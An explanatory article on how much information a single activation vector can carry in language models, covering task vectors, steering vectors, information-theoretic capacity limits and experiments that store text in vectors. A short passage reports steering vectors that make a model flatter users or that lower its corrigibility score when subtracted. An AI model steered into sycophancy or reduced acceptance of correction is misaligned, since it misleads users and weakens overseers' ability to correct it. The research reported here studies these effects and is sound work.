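# How much of a task can a single activation vector carry?

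## What does it mean for a vector to carry a task?

A large language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. People usually change its behaviour by retraining it, which alters its weights (the billions of numbers inside it), or by changing the prompt. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also changed behaviour by adding a single vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, to the model's intermediate results while it runs, leaving the weights and the prompt unchanged. The model may then produce antonyms, answer in French, or flatter the user without being prompted to.

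The claim that a vector "carries" a task can mean several different things, and people often take evidence for one meaning as evidence for another.

### Where the vector goes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a list of d numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to the current one, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron then transforms the result. Neither component overwrites the list. Each adds its output to it, so the list at a given position after layer l is

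hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where aₗ is the combined output of the attention heads and mₗ the output of the perceptron. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They liken its dimensions to bandwidth, since all the layers communicate through it. Whatever one layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. The same goes for a vector that a researcher adds from outside, which is why it can still have an effect many layers further on.

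An *activation* is the list of numbers at one layer and one token position, and its length d is the model's width. LLaMA 7B, which appears in the early experiments, has a width of 4,096. Kimi K3, a large open-weight model of 2026, has a width of 7,168 and 93 layers, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026). An *activation offset* is any fixed vector that is added to an activation or replaces it. Some newer designs, such as the model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), have several parallel residual streams that the layers mix, so "add a vector to the residual stream" could mean more than one operation. The experiments below all used models with one stream.

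A *task* here is a rule that gives a probability distribution over outputs for each input. For the antonym task and the input "big", the rule might give "small" a probability of 0.8 and "little" most of the rest. A *behavioural objective* specifies outputs more loosely, as a preference that applies across situations. For example, "do not flatter the user" ranks the possible replies in any conversation without making one of them the correct reply.

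### Getting a task vector out of a prompt

If a prompt reads "hot → cold, up → down, big →", a good model continues with "small". This is in-context learning: the model does a new task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. A *task vector* is an activation offset that someone extracts from such a prompt. The procedure goes like this:

1. Run the model on the prompt with the examples, and stop at some middle layer L.
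2. Copy the activation at the final arrow. This is the task vector. The word "big" is only a dummy here, and nobody needs its antonym.
3. Start a fresh run on a prompt with no examples, say "wet →".
4. When this run reaches layer L, replace the activation at the arrow with the copied one, and let the remaining layers finish.

If the model now answers "dry", everything it used from the examples has passed through d numbers at one position. The word "wet" does not have to pass through them, because attention heads in later layers can still read it from its own position. The vector is extracted with a dummy word before the arrow because the activation at the arrow also contains information about the preceding word. If that word were "wet", the vector could simply contain the answer.

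Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, ran this procedure on 18 tasks and seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The tasks were small and had one-token answers, such as the next letter of the alphabet, the plural of a noun, the capital of a country or the translation of a word. They chose L by trying different layers on a separate set of examples. On average the vector kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, while the same models with neither examples nor vector reached 10–20%.

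The averages hide a good deal of variation, as a few of their results show:

| Model and task | No examples | Task vector | Examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, antonyms | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA 13B, English to French | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Pythia 12B, English to French | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Pythia 2.8B, English to Spanish | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| GPT-J 6B, next letter | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

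In the last row, the vector did better than the examples it came from. In the row above, the vector lost most of what the examples had contributed.

Hendel and colleagues ran two further tests of whether these vectors represent the task rather than the particular examples. First, they made 50 vectors per task from different examples and dummy words, and the vectors formed separate clusters, one per task. Second, they inserted the vector for one task while the prompt contained examples of another. When the prompt contained past-tense examples and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two of the algorithmic tasks, the model performed the vector's task less often, 77% and 78% of the time.

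The effect is real, but the 80–90% figure doesn't extend to tasks in general. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, tried the same kind of vector on nine text-classification tasks with Llama 2 7B. Average accuracy was 58.1% without examples, 66.2% with the vector and 76.4% with the examples, so the vector recovered about 44% of the gain. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, got 63.5%, 70.8% and 82.7% on eight such tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, a recovery of about 38%. Perhaps the vector recovers less on sentence classification because the examples have to convey more, both the set of labels and where the borders between them lie. Kwon and colleagues reached 75.5% with their own method, but it computes a new vector for each query instead of using a fixed offset. They also point out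 that accuracy is an indirect measure, and they compare the whole distribution over answers with the one that the examples produce. That comparison fits the definition of a task given above better than accuracy does.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about which activations count as task vectors. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, summed the average outputs of a small set of attention heads (ten in GPT-J) and added the result to the residual stream, whereas Hendel and colleagues had replaced an activation. Across six tasks, this raised GPT-J's accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only queries that the model could answer when given ten examples. Adding the layer's average activation instead raised it to only 9.5%. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers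 from scratch on linear regression and found that the vectors do emerge, but often weakly, and that they did not emerge at all with an arrow-like token between input and output. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) still describes the matter as "somewhat controversial". Finding a vector that works shows that one exists for that model and task, but a failed search may only mean that the researcher looked in the wrong place.

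### Steering vectors

A behavioural objective has no list of input-output pairs to put in a prompt, so researchers usually go about it differently. They collect texts that show a trait and texts that show its opposite, average the activations over each set, and subtract:

v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

If the two averages begin (2.0, 0.5, …) and (1.2, 0.5, …), the vector begins (0.8, 0, …). The subtraction cancels out what the two sets have in common. To use the vector, researchers multiply it by a chosen strength and add it to the model's activations as the model writes its reply. A vector meant to shift a trait or behaviour in this way is called a *steering vector*. Researchers can also train one directly. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises an early version of the subtraction method, which used a single pair of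 prompts.

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built each vector from many pairs of prompts, often hundreds. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the answer letter that matched the behaviour and the other with the letter that didn't. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the answer that showed corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or change) rose from 0.57 to 0.83 when they added the vector and fell to 0.45 when they subtracted it. The method was of little use on the sycophancy questions, where the score fell from 0.63 to 0.60 with the vector added and to 0.56 with it subtracted. The sycophancy vector did have a visible effect on answers to open-ended questions, which the multiple-choice score doesn't measure.

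The subtraction isolates the trait only if the two sets of texts differ in nothing else. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that they often also differ in length, syntax or answer format, and that the vector may then encode those differences. The label "corrigibility vector" is the researcher's description of the two sets of texts, and how well it fits the vector has to be tested.

### Bits

To ask how much fits into a vector one needs a unit. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, laid the foundations for measuring information in bits. The *entropy* of an unknown quantity is the average number of bits it takes to specify it, if one uses short codes for likely values and long codes for unlikely ones:

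H = −Σ p log₂ p

Suppose someone picks a task for a model at random: translation with probability 1/2, antonyms with probability 1/4, and plurals and capital cities with probability 1/8 each. Translation then needs a one-bit code, antonyms a two-bit code, and the other two tasks three-bit codes. The average code length is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits.

*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one thing reduces the entropy of another. Suppose a vector lets us tell translation apart from the other three tasks but does not help us tell those three apart. Half of the time, the task is translation and no uncertainty remains. The other half of the time, three candidates remain, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and an entropy of 1.5 bits. The remaining entropy averages 0.75 bits, so the mutual information between the vector and the task is 1.75 − 0.75 = 1 bit. Mutual information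 depends on the set of possible tasks. If everyone already knows that the task will be translation, the task's entropy is zero and no vector can convey information about it, however well the vector works.

### Four quantities that "carry" can refer to

For a vector that makes LLaMA 13B translate English words into French, we can ask how many bits the vector can store, how many bits the task needs, which input-output mappings adding the vector can produce, and how many features we can read back out of it. The answers differ even in this simple case.

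LLaMA 13B has a width of 5,120, so at 16 bits per number, one activation vector can store at most 81,920 bits. A frozen model (one whose weights are left unchanged) may not be able to use all of that capacity, but researchers have recovered whole passages of text from a single trained vector.

A task can need far fewer bits than the ceiling or far more, depending on what the model can already do. If the model can already perform 1,024 equally likely tasks, picking out "translate to French" takes 10 bits. If the vector also had to supply the French, even a bare word list that assigns each of 50,000 English words one of 50,000 French words would take about 15.6 bits per entry, or 780,000 bits in total. That is more than nine times the ceiling, even without grammar. The vector therefore cannot contain French and can only select something that the weights already contain.

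Todd and colleagues describe a task vector as a trigger for a procedure that the model carries out, and the experiments fit this description. Pythia 12B and LLaMA 13B have the same width, but with a vector for English to French, Pythia scored 0.48 and LLaMA scored 0.70. With examples in the prompt, they scored 0.54 and 0.84, so each vector brought its model most of the way to its score with examples. Todd and colleagues extracted their English–French vector from pairs of single words, but when they added it to GPT-J, the model completed 'The word "daily" means' with the phrase "tous les jours". In their tests, the effect dropped sharply when they added a vector in the late layers, where little of the network remains to carry out the procedure.

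Selecting a task that a model can already perform takes so little of a vector's capacity that one vector can select several. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) reports that a single trained vector could get a model to perform up to nine tasks with no measurable loss, even in a model with a width of only 1,024.

A vector might have room for a full description of a rule and still fail to make the frozen layers follow it. It adds the same offset whatever the input, so any difference in how the model treats "dog" and "house" has to come from the input itself and the layers that process it. Single vectors do fail on some mappings that have to run in both directions.

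Reading a task from a vector is different from using the vector to make a model perform it. One common method is to train a linear probe, a linear function that predicts one property from an activation. Another is to convert the vector directly into the tokens it would favour as output. When Hendel and colleagues converted a French-to-English vector from LLaMA 13B this way, the top tokens included "English" and "translate". Todd and colleagues got nonsense from their English–French vector, even though it produced correct translations 44.7% of the time. They also constructed new vectors to match the top 100 tokens of the originals. For antonyms, the match was close but accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8%, so those tokens did not capture most of what made the original vector work. *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (2026) still describes how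 task information is organised inside such vectors as only partially understood.

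## How many bits can one vector store?

A vector of d numbers with b bits each has at most 2^(d × b) possible values, so it can distinguish at most that many messages and store at most d × b bits. Llama 3.1 8B has a width of 4,096 and usually runs with 16-bit numbers, which gives a limit of 65,536 bits. Picking one token from its vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17 bits, so the limit corresponds to roughly 3,860 tokens of arbitrary text. No training method can exceed it, because two messages with the same vector produce the same output when the prompt is the same.

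The ceiling counts every bit pattern, but a model does not respond differently to each one. If two vectors differ only in the last digit of one number, the model will probably write the same text for both. Some differences disappear even earlier. When someone adds an offset to an activation, the computer rounds the sum to 16 bits, which erases any component of the offset that is tiny next to the activation's own value. The more useful number is how many offsets have different effects on the rest of the network.

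### Counting distinguishable offsets

Suppose a researcher builds offsets from only k directions, all at right angles to each other, and chooses a strength for each. The offset's length cannot exceed R, because very large offsets wreck the model's output. The network cannot distinguish two strengths that differ by less than s. Each direction then has about R/s usable strengths, k directions have (R/s)ᵏ combinations, and the capacity is

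log₂ (R/s)ᵏ = k × log₂(R/s) bits

One direction with 16 distinguishable strengths gives log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Ten such directions give about 1.1 trillion combinations, or 40 bits.

The formula is approximate. Strengths can be negative, which adds combinations, but the total length must stay below R, so ten strengths cannot all reach their maximum at once, which removes some. With ten directions these two corrections nearly cancel, and a count by volume gives about 41 bits. With many more directions the limit on total length matters more, and the formula overestimates the number of bits.

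Extra directions add more capacity than extra precision does. If the network could distinguish steps half as large, the capacity of the ten directions would rise from 40 bits to 50. Using twenty directions with the original step size would raise the total to 80.

A model's specification doesn't list s, but *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how coarse it can be. The researchers added a vector for a concept such as "origami" or "betrayal" to Llama 3.1 8B's activations over two sentences, at a different strength for each, and asked the model which sentence had the stronger "injected thought". With strengths of 3 and 7, the model was right at most 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At that accuracy, its answer conveys only about a third of a bit about which strength was greater. Strengths of 3 and 5 were harder to tell apart, and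 accuracy fell to chance when the vectors were added at layer 15 or later. The added vector also shrank along its own direction in later layers, so the network partly cancels what a researcher adds to the residual stream.

These figures may understate what the network can distinguish. In a version with five sentences, all 32 attention heads in the layer just after the injection picked out the right sentence every time, but the model predicted the right answer only about 72% of the time, so some of the information never reached the answer. A steering vector's effect on tone could also vary more finely with strength than the model can report in words. So s probably has different values for different outputs of the same model.

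### Sentences in the middle of GPT-2

One can also measure capacity without knowing s, by training a vector to make a frozen model produce a given text and testing how much text can be recovered this way. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, did this with the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and a width of 768. For each sentence, they started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step to make the sentence more probable. Then they had the model generate text from only a start token and the vector.

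The results are BLEU scores, which measure how many short word sequences two texts share and reach 100 when the texts match. At layer 6, an offset scored 100 when added at every token position and 99.8 when added only at the first. The same procedure scored 34 at the embedding layer, where tokens first become vectors, and 7 just before the output.

Subramani and colleagues also tried placing trained vectors in front of the input, as if they were extra tokens. One such vector scored 81.7 and fifty scored 98.5, a little less than a single offset in the middle. *Memory Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2025) later found a similar weakness. With one trained input vector, GPT-2 reproduced 11 of 20 passages of 100 characters and none of 20 passages of 1,000 characters, while Llama 3.1 8B reproduced all of them.

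Another of the GPT-2 experiments comes close to a test of the counting argument. The researchers restricted the offset to a smaller number of random directions, which they fixed in advance:

| Directions available | 192 | 384 | 576 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 43 | 83 | 94 | 100 |

Short sentences survived even with 192 directions and long ones did not, as one would expect if fewer directions hold fewer bits.

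Sentences from books were also easier to recover than the same sentences with their tokens shuffled, and random tokens were hardest. GPT-2 can predict a good part of an ordinary sentence, so the vector only has to supply the rest. But these sentences were too short to show the limit. The researchers estimate that a 128-word passage takes 7,168 bits (896 bytes) as plain text, while a GPT-2 vector can hold at most 12,288 bits.

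### Whole chapters in front of Llama

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) lengthened the text until the method failed. They trained one vector per text, for up to 5,000 steps, with the model frozen. They placed this vector in front of the text as an input, where the first token's embedding would normally be, rather than adding it to an existing activation.

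They report three measures. *Decoding capacity* is the length of the longest text for which the model gets more than 99% of the tokens right. They score this with teacher forcing, where the model sees the true preceding text at every step, even if it has just made a mistake. *Token gain* is the number of tokens the model gets right with the vector minus the number it gets right without it. *Information gain*, the closest of the three to storage capacity, is the drop in the model's total uncertainty about the text, in bits. For example, if the vector raises the probability of the correct next token from 1/8 to 1/2, the uncertainty about that token falls from 3 bits to 1, a gain of 2 bits. Information gain is the sum of these gains over the whole text.

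On passages from PG-19, a collection of old Project Gutenberg books, Llama 3.1 8B had a decoding capacity of 1,568 tokens, a token gain of about 1,094 and an information gain of 4,866 bits. With random words, the decoding capacity fell to 792 tokens, but the information gain was still 4,541 bits. The model could not predict random words from context, so the vector had to store more bits for each. Fan fiction from after the model's release gave the same decoding capacity as PG-19 and an information gain of 4,769 bits, so the model was probably not just recalling old books from its training data.

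| Model | Width | Ceiling at 16 bits | Gain on books (bits) | Gain on random words (bits) | Books, share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 12,288 | 396 | 501 | 3.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 32,768 | 793 | 1,108 | 2.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,560 | 40,960 | 740 | 1,026 | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 32,768 | 2,120 | 2,265 | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 4,866 | 4,541 | 7.4% |

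So the best of these models reached about 7% of the ceiling. Width alone does not explain the differences. Llama 3.2 1B stored more than two and a half times as much as Pythia 1.4B, which has the same width, and the wider Pythia 2.8B stored slightly less than Pythia 1.4B. Kuratov and colleagues suspect that better pre-training lets a model use more of the vector.

Within one model, the maximum number of bits of uncertainty a vector could remove was quite stable. If the model's total uncertainty about a text was below that maximum, a vector could remove all of it. For longer texts, the vector removed about the maximum and left the rest, as a store of fixed size would.

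Some of the unused 93% goes to duplicate vectors for the same text, each of which takes up a pattern that could have represented another text. When Kuratov and colleagues trained several vectors for the same text from different random starts, the results were often no more alike than vectors for different texts, and points on a straight line between two of them produced errors. In the middle of GPT-2, by contrast, eight offsets for the same sentence formed a tight cluster, and their average still recovered the sentence almost perfectly.

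The vector takes 8,192 bytes on disk, somewhat more than the 1,568 tokens would take as plain text, so it is still not a good way to compress text.

### When 99% is not enough

A model that gets 99% of tokens right under teacher forcing can still fail completely when it generates text on its own. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) trained vectors by the earlier method and then let the models generate freely. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 99.1% with teacher forcing and 0.4% without it. The few errors under teacher forcing were mostly in the first two tokens, and after a wrong start the model wrote a different text. In another run, teacher-forced accuracy was 99.96%, but free generation averaged 40% with a standard deviation of 49 points. A spread that large usually means that some texts were reproduced in full and others failed almost immediately.

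Their own method begins with a vector that reproduces a single token. They add the next token to the target, adjust the vector until the model reproduces the whole target correctly, and repeat until the optimisation runs out of steps. By this stricter standard, Llama 3.1 8B held 1,438 ± 380 tokens, or 4,391 bits, which is 6.7% of the ceiling. The earlier estimate of capacity therefore still holds fairly well, even though many of the earlier vectors did not work in practice. An extra training term, which kept activations in the early layers close to their usual values, raised the figures to 1,795 tokens and 5,605 bits. So the measurements depend on the optimiser as well as the model, and a better search might find vectors that hold more.

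The number of steps each token took also supports measuring capacity in bits. Tokens to which the frozen model assigned lower probability generally needed more steps, with rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.59 in four models.

Tarasov and colleagues checked each vector for perfect reconstruction using teacher forcing and reasoned that free generation must then be perfect too. That holds only if the computer does the arithmetic in exactly the same way both times. In ordinary free generation, their standard vectors for Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 1.4B reproduced only about 70% of the text. Training had stopped as soon as the correct token scored barely higher than the runner-up, so a tiny rounding difference could reverse the order. When the researchers required a clear lead and gave more weight to tokens that lacked one, Llama 3.1 8B reproduced its texts perfectly in ordinary generation, but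 the vector held only 700 tokens. A vector that has to withstand small arithmetic errors has fewer distinguishable values, which corresponds to a larger step size s in the counting argument. Tarasov and colleagues would rather fix the arithmetic, which doesn't reduce capacity.

Their experiment with fixed directions matters more for steering, where people often reuse the same few directions. With SmolLM2 1.7B, they trained 256 directions shared by 50 texts, with a separate set of 256 strengths for each text. This stored 742 tokens and 2,566 bits per text. When they kept the directions and trained new strengths for 50 other texts, capacity fell to about 9 tokens and 36 bits. At 4 bits per direction, the formula gives 1,024 bits. The counting argument assumes that the network responds usefully to every combination of strengths, and here it mostly didn't. The shared directions had worked for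 the original texts because training had fitted them to those texts. This may partly be a weakness of input vectors, since the random directions in the middle of GPT-2 did work for whole short sentences.

### What the frozen model contributes

Text stored in a vector is useful only if the remaining layers can decode it. To see how much the layers matter, Tarasov and colleagues cut models down to their first few layers, briefly trained the shortened models to repair the damage, and measured how many tokens one vector could hold.

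| Model (total layers) | First 1 | First 2 | First 4 | First 8 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B (24) | 50 | 241 | 404 | 455 | 335 |
| Qwen3 4B (36) | 79 | 147 | 192 | 421 | 512 |
| Qwen3 8B (36) | 119 | 180 | 304 | 625 | 774 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32) | 97 | 184 | 400 | – | 1,438 |

Capacity grows mostly with depth, but also with width. In three SmolLM2 models cut to eight layers each, one vector held 42 tokens at a width of 576, 85 at 960 and 429 at 2,048. The researchers' intuition is that width provides room to store the encoded tokens, which the layers then decode.

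SmolLM2 1.7B does not quite fit the trend they call monotonic, since it held more with eight layers than with all 24. This may be because the shortened model had received extra training and the full one had not.

All the figures for Llama, Qwen and SmolLM2 come from input vectors, while steering usually adds an offset in a middle layer. An input vector has its own token position and passes through every layer, where later tokens can attend to it. An offset is added to an activation that already contains information, and only the remaining layers process it. Judging by the depth results, an offset should hold less. But GPT-2 stored sentences better in its middle layers than at its input. Neither Kuratov and colleagues nor Tarasov and colleagues measured the information gain of a mid-layer offset, so 4,900 bits could be too high or too low for a steering vector in a model of this size.

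### Reproducing a text and using it

A vector that makes a model reproduce a text perfectly can make the same model worse at other tasks. Tarasov and colleagues tested this on two sets of multiple-choice questions: HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a short scene, and ARC-Easy, which covers school science. For each question, they trained a vector to reproduce the prompt, then placed that vector before the full prompt. Since the model still had the whole prompt, a harmless vector would not have changed its accuracy.

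Storing the prompt in a vector lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 61.9% to 40.8% on HellaSwag and from 63.5% to 43.3% on ARC-Easy, where guessing gives 25%. Pythia 1.4B and SmolLM2 1.7B also lost accuracy on both. Faulty storage cannot explain the drop, because the scores with a vector include only cases where the vector reproduced the prompt perfectly under teacher forcing.

They also used MMLU, a set of exam questions for which the model had to write out its answer after five worked examples. Llama 3.1 8B normally scored 63.2%. With a vector that stored the five examples, followed by the question as ordinary text, it scored 48.1%. A random vector left the score at 62.7%, so an unfamiliar vector at the start of the prompt is not enough to cause the drop. When the vector stored the question as well, the model produced no readable answer. It may have started repeating the stored prompt,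 because the vector had been trained to make the model reproduce it.

The researchers blocked attention to the vector in selected layers to find where the damage arises. Blocking it in the first several layers of Llama 3.1 8B restored normal HellaSwag accuracy but also destroyed the reconstruction. Blocking it in the late layers, where the vector received the most attention, changed little. Evidently, the early-layer computations that recover the stored text also disrupt how the model reads the rest of its prompt.

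This limits what we can conclude from the 4,900-bit figure. Information gain measures how far a vector determines one particular text. A model has to apply knowledge of a task to inputs that are not stored in the vector, and the cramming experiments did not train for that. Sastre and Rosá tried to use their stored passages for something other than reproduction and could not, although they suspect the model could learn to do so with some fine-tuning. Hendel and colleagues' task vectors did work on new words, but selecting a task the model already knows can take far fewer bits than storing a page of a novel.

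The damage probably depends in part on what the vector is trained to do. In a small test with SmolLM2 1.7B, Tarasov and colleagues stored 32-token passages and let the model continue past the end of each. A second language model judged 8 of 16 continuations coherent when the vectors were trained only to reproduce the passages, and 10 of 16 when training also kept the activations close to their usual values. Both kinds of vector reproduced the passages equally well.

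## How few bits does a task need?

A frozen model already has most of the information needed for a familiar task such as translation, so a vector only has to supply the rest. How much it must supply depends on what the model learned in training, how many other tasks the user might have wanted, and how many mistakes the user will accept.

### Trading bits for mistakes

Information theory describes this trade-off with the *rate-distortion function*. Suppose a task T comes from a set of possible tasks with known probabilities, and someone picks a vector V to convey it. The *distortion* d(T, V) measures how far the frozen model's behaviour with V departs from T. The function is then

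R(D) = min I(T; V), subject to an average d(T, V) of at most D

where I(T; V) is the mutual information between the task and the vector. The minimum runs over all rules for picking a vector, including rules that pick partly at random. R(D) is therefore the fewest bits about the task that the vector must carry to keep the average distortion at or below D.

The simplest distortion measure is the error rate, the share of inputs for which the model's top answer is wrong. A finer one is the divergence between two distributions over answers, Σ p log₂(p/q), where p is the probability that the task gives an answer and q is the probability that the steered model gives it. Suppose an antonym task gives "small" a probability of 0.8 and "little" 0.2, and the steered model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The top answer is still right, so the error rate is zero, but the divergence is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.6) + 0.2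 × log₂(0.2/0.4), or about 0.13 bits. Both measures are averages, so they can stay low even when the model does badly on a few rare inputs.

Now take the earlier example of a model that can already perform 1,024 equally likely tasks, and let the distortion be 1 if the vector selects the wrong task and 0 if it selects the right one. If no mistakes are acceptable, the vector needs the full 10 bits. If the vector may select the wrong task 10% of the time, it can leave some uncertainty in place. Someone who saw only the vector would not know whether it was one of the wrong ones, an uncertainty of H(0.1) ≈ 0.469 bits. In the 10% of cases where it was wrong, they would also not know which of the other 1,023 tasks the user wanted. The vector has to remove only what remains:

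R(0.1) = 10 − H(0.1) − 0.1 × log₂ 1,023 ≈ 10 − 0.469 − 1.000 ≈ 8.5 bits

If half of the selections may be wrong, 4 bits are enough.

These savings are hard to achieve with a single vector. Making vectors for 922 of the tasks and ignoring the other 102 gives the right task 90% of the time, but choosing among 922 vectors still takes 9.85 bits. Codes get close to 8.5 bits only by encoding a long series of task choices together, so for one vector and one task, R(D) is a lower limit on the number of bits needed.

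Allowing mistakes that don't matter saves more bits. Suppose the 1,024 tasks fall into 256 groups of four near-duplicates, such as translation into French with slightly different punctuation. If the user doesn't mind mix-ups within a group, the vector only has to identify the group, which takes 8 bits.

### Tasks the model does not know

A 10-bit code is enough only because the model can already carry out the task. A table that pairs each of 1,000 invented names with a random number from 1 to 1,024 needs far more, even though it is much smaller than the earlier French word list. Each number takes 10 bits, so specifying the whole table takes 10,000 bits. A 10-bit code can distinguish only 1,024 of the 1,024¹⁰⁰⁰ possible tables. If 10% of the entries may be wrong, applying the formula above to each entry gives a total of about 8,530 bits, which is still more than any single vector held in the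 storage experiments.

Few real tasks are random tables. A model's training data may never have included the instruction to translate a word into French and then reverse its letters, but if the model can do both steps, a short code can still specify the combination. The number of bits a task needs is the length of the shortest description that the frozen model can act on. A sentence that is clear to a person is useless as a code if the model cannot do what the sentence describes. The same task might therefore take 10 bits in one model and be impossible to elicit with a single vector in another.

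### Limits when the model is fixed

In the usual rate-distortion problem, we can design both the encoder and the decoder. Here the decoder is the frozen model, so we can design only the encoder. In *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*, Nagle, Girish and colleagues (2024) worked out the limits under this restriction for a related problem, in which a compressor shortens a long prompt and the model then answers a question about it.

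The rate is the length of the shortened prompt divided by the length of the original, averaged over prompts. Distortion is either 0/1 loss, which counts wrong answers, or log loss, which rises as the model gives the correct answer less probability. The goal is to find the lowest distortion possible at each rate.

In Nagle and colleagues' framework, a compressor is a table that gives, for each prompt, the probability of using each possible shorter version. The average length and the average distortion are both weighted sums of these probabilities, so the best compressor is the solution to a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve exactly. This one is too large to solve directly, so they solve an equivalent problem that sets a penalty weight on length and picks, for each prompt, the version with the lowest total of distortion and penalty weight × relative length.

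For example, suppose a full prompt has a distortion of 0.2, a version half as long has 0.3, and a version a tenth as long has 1.0. Each version's total is its distortion plus a weight times its length, measured as a fraction of the full prompt, and the lowest total is best. With a weight of 0.5, the totals are 0.70, 0.55 and 1.05, so the half-length version is best. With a weight of 2, they are 2.2, 1.3 and 1.2, so the shortest is best. Trying every weight traces out the whole curve.

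Measuring the distortions takes the most compute, because the model has to run on every candidate prompt. To keep the number of candidates manageable, the researchers used strings of four to ten binary digits, with seven questions such as whether the string is a palindrome or how many 1s it contains. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on this data and then froze it. Most existing compression methods fell far short of the limit. A compressor that knows the question can do much better than one that doesn't. Only one practical method, a new one from Nagle and colleagues, beat the best possible compressor that doesn't know the question. The best short prompts even led to lower distortion than the full prompts.

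For a small set of ordinary English prompts, the only compressed versions considered were those with some tokens deleted. The best of these had much lower distortion than the full prompts, with about 70% fewer tokens if the compressor was given the question and about 40% fewer if it was not.

A fixed offset resembles a compressor that does not know the question, since the same offset has to serve every input. That may be part of why the vectors Kwon and colleagues compute for each query do better than fixed ones. Existing compression methods also fall short of the limit, so a weak task vector shouldn't be taken as proof that no strong one exists.

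These numbers do not carry over to vectors. A rate in tokens counts a predictable prompt the same as a surprising one of equal length, so it does not measure mutual information. The linear program also requires a list of all the candidates, which is impossible for a vector with 65,536 bits because it has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. Nagle and colleagues leave out trained input vectors. For vectors, the evidence comes from training very small updates and measuring how well they work. If an update of n bits is enough for a task, the task needs at most n bits with that model.

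### One vector per layer

Most of this evidence is about mathematics, because computers can check the answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to each problem, a program rewards those with correct final answers, and training makes similar solutions more likely. This training normally changes all of the model's weights. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze the weights and trained one steering vector for each layer, which they added to the residual stream at every token position.

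They compared the vectors with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, a common method that adds a trained matrix of low rank to each weight matrix. The two benchmarks were GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. These are the scores, in per cent, with training and testing on the same benchmark:

| Model and benchmark | Untrained | Vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
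|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B, GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B, MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

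For Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors recovered 92% of the gain on GSM8K and 80% on MATH. The untrained scores near zero exaggerate how much the model had to learn, because even a correct answer scored nothing unless the model put it in a special box. A good part of the jump from 1% to 70% probably came from learning to use the box.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with a width of 4,096, so training one vector per layer means training 131,072 numbers, or about 2.1 million bits at 16 bits each. The task needs at most that many bits, and evidently far fewer.

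A follow-up paper, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), lowered the limit by training a vector in just one layer at a time. Untrained, Qwen2.5 Math 7B averaged 14.3% over six mathematics benchmarks when it sampled its answers from its own probabilities. A single vector in one of the better middle layers raised this to about 40%, compared with 42.9% for vectors in all layers and 43.8% for full fine-tuning. One vector for this model holds 57,344 bits. But the untrained model also reached 24.8% when it took the most likely token at every step, so more than a third of the gain was available without a vector.

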